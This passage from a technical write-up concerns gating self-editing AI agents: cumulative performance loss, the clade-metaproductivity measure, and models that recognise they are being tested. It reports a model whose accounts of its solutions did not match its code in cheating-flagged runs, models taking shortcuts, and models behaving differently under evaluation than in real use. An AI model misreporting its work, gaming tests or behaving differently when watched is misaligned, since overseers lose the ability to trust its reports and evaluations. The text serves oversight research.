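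Reviewers have to read the files as well as the agent's account of them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports skimming some runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations seemed honest, so peralice at first suspected a fault in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code.

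### Small losses that add up

If 50 accepted edits each reduce the agent's performance by 0.5%, about 78% of the original performance remains (0.995⁵⁰). Testing each candidate only against its immediate parent is very unlikely to reveal this decline. The table assumes an original success rate of 90% and 80% power, and uses the earlier formula for the number of trials per version.

| Accepted edits | Performance left | Success rate | Trials per version to detect the fall from the original |
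|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 89.6% | 71,000 |
| 10 | 95.1% | 85.6% | 860 |
| 25 | 88.2% | 79.4% | 180 |
| 50 | 77.8% | 70.0% | 60 |

The first row also shows roughly how many trials a comparison with the parent requires at the start. The supervisor would need about 71,000 trials per version to detect one such edit, but only about 60 to detect the combined effect of all 50 by running the current build beside the original.

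The calculation assumes that every edit makes the agent worse. If each edit were equally likely to gain or lose 0.5%, the total after 50 edits would usually be within about 4% of the starting point. One reason to expect more losses than gains among edits that the gate does not detect is that an agent typically proposes an edit to fix one failure, and the edit may slightly disturb everything else, for instance by adding text to every prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna's decline as its approved rules accumulated may be an example.

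Comparing with a fixed older build can miss a recent decline. An agent whose score rose from 60% to 90% and then fell to 75% still beats the original. The supervisor should therefore also keep the best build so far as a second reference, after confirming its score on new tasks. Old builds can also stop working when an outside service changes, which makes the comparison impossible.

The fixed comparison doesn't show which edit caused the damage. If one edit caused most of it, the supervisor can test the build halfway through the sequence, then keep halving the faulty part, and find that edit among 50 in about six comparisons. If all 50 edits each did a little damage, no single edit is responsible, and the supervisor would have to return to the older build and add back only the edits that are clearly worth keeping.

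Running both comparisons makes sense. Testing against the parent catches a bad edit before it goes live and shows which edit it was. Testing against a fixed build can happen less often, perhaps after every ten adoptions, with more trials each time.

### Edits that make later edits worse

A candidate can do its ordinary work well and still be worse at writing the next candidate. For example, an edit might limit Loom's read_file to the first 500 lines of a file to save tokens. In a test on small files, the canary would do as well as before. But if any of the agent's own source files were longer than 500 lines, it could no longer read them in full, and its later edits would be worse.

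Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, studied how well a version's current benchmark score predicts what its descendants achieve. They arrange the versions in a tree, in which each new version is a child of the one that wrote it. A version and all its descendants form its *clade*, a term from biology. The *clade-metaproductivity* (CMP) of version a is the expected quality of the best version in its clade when the budget runs out:

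CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every a′ in the clade of a

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that version a′ solves. This form of the definition assumes that the system can tell which final version is really the best. Since nobody can know the outcome in advance, the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passed tests in the clade / all tests in the clade

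A weak version whose children do well therefore gets a good estimate, and the system is more likely to build on it again.

Wang and colleagues compared this estimate with ordinary benchmark scores by running three systems and analyzing the resulting trees of versions. For each version, they took the best average score among its descendants and correlated it with the measure the system had used to choose versions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

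| System | Measure it uses | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | Benchmark performance | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark performance | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of the clade | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Measured by squared correlation, benchmark performance accounted for only 8–20% of the variation in what a version's descendants achieved, while the clade estimate accounted for 39–61%. Wang and colleagues left the branch with the best descendant out of each clade estimate to avoid using a result to predict itself.

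The evidence against benchmark scores is stronger than the evidence for replacing them with the clade estimate. The correlations in the table give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without that weighting, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench drops to 0.512, not far above the 0.444 and 0.406 for benchmark performance, though on Polyglot it rises above 0.87. Each system also produced its own tree of versions, so the three rows describe different sets of versions. The Huxley-Gödel Machine found the best final agent on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, but its score of 56.7% was only two tasks better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 53.3%.

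A gate can't use the clade estimate when it first judges a candidate, because the candidate has no descendants yet. To create one, the supervisor could ask the canary to write a small edit to its own code on the fork, then build the result and give it a task. If this child fails where the baseline copy's child succeeds, the candidate may have damaged its ability to edit itself. One child is enough to expose a broken update path, which Cambrian's test misses, but it is little evidence of how the next 50 edits will go.

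Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP values could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that only the quality of the final version matters. That assumption suits a search for a good coding agent, but a live email assistant deals with customers the whole time and cannot serve them badly now to get a better version later.

### When the model recognises a test

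A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias the result in either direction. The model may behave well because of the test, or badly because it can see that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations. According to Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

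Recognizing a test may not fully explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told the agents only that they were being evaluated, performance did not change significantly. Telling them the test's correct objective or a wrong one changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models is a small sample.

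Other models seem to react differently. In peralice's tentative experiment, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53% (Fable 5.1). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that recognition of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

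A baseline copy removes some of this bias, because any behaviour change common to both versions cancels out when the gate compares them. The canary's absolute success rate may still be misleading. The comparison can also be misleading if the candidate edits the prompt, because the new wording may change how the model interprets the test.

The supervisor can check how artificial a trial looks with a method from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares how often the model mentions being in a test during the trial with how often it does so in real use. A much higher rate on the fork suggests that the tasks or simulated services are unrealistic. A low rate is less informative, because the model may recognize the test without mentioning it.

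Replaying real sessions helps, but Infobae reports that OpenAI found models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool results even when the conversation is real. A test that one generation of models mistakes for real work may also look artificial to the next. When the provider releases a new model, the supervisor should recheck the test tasks before trusting the canary's results.
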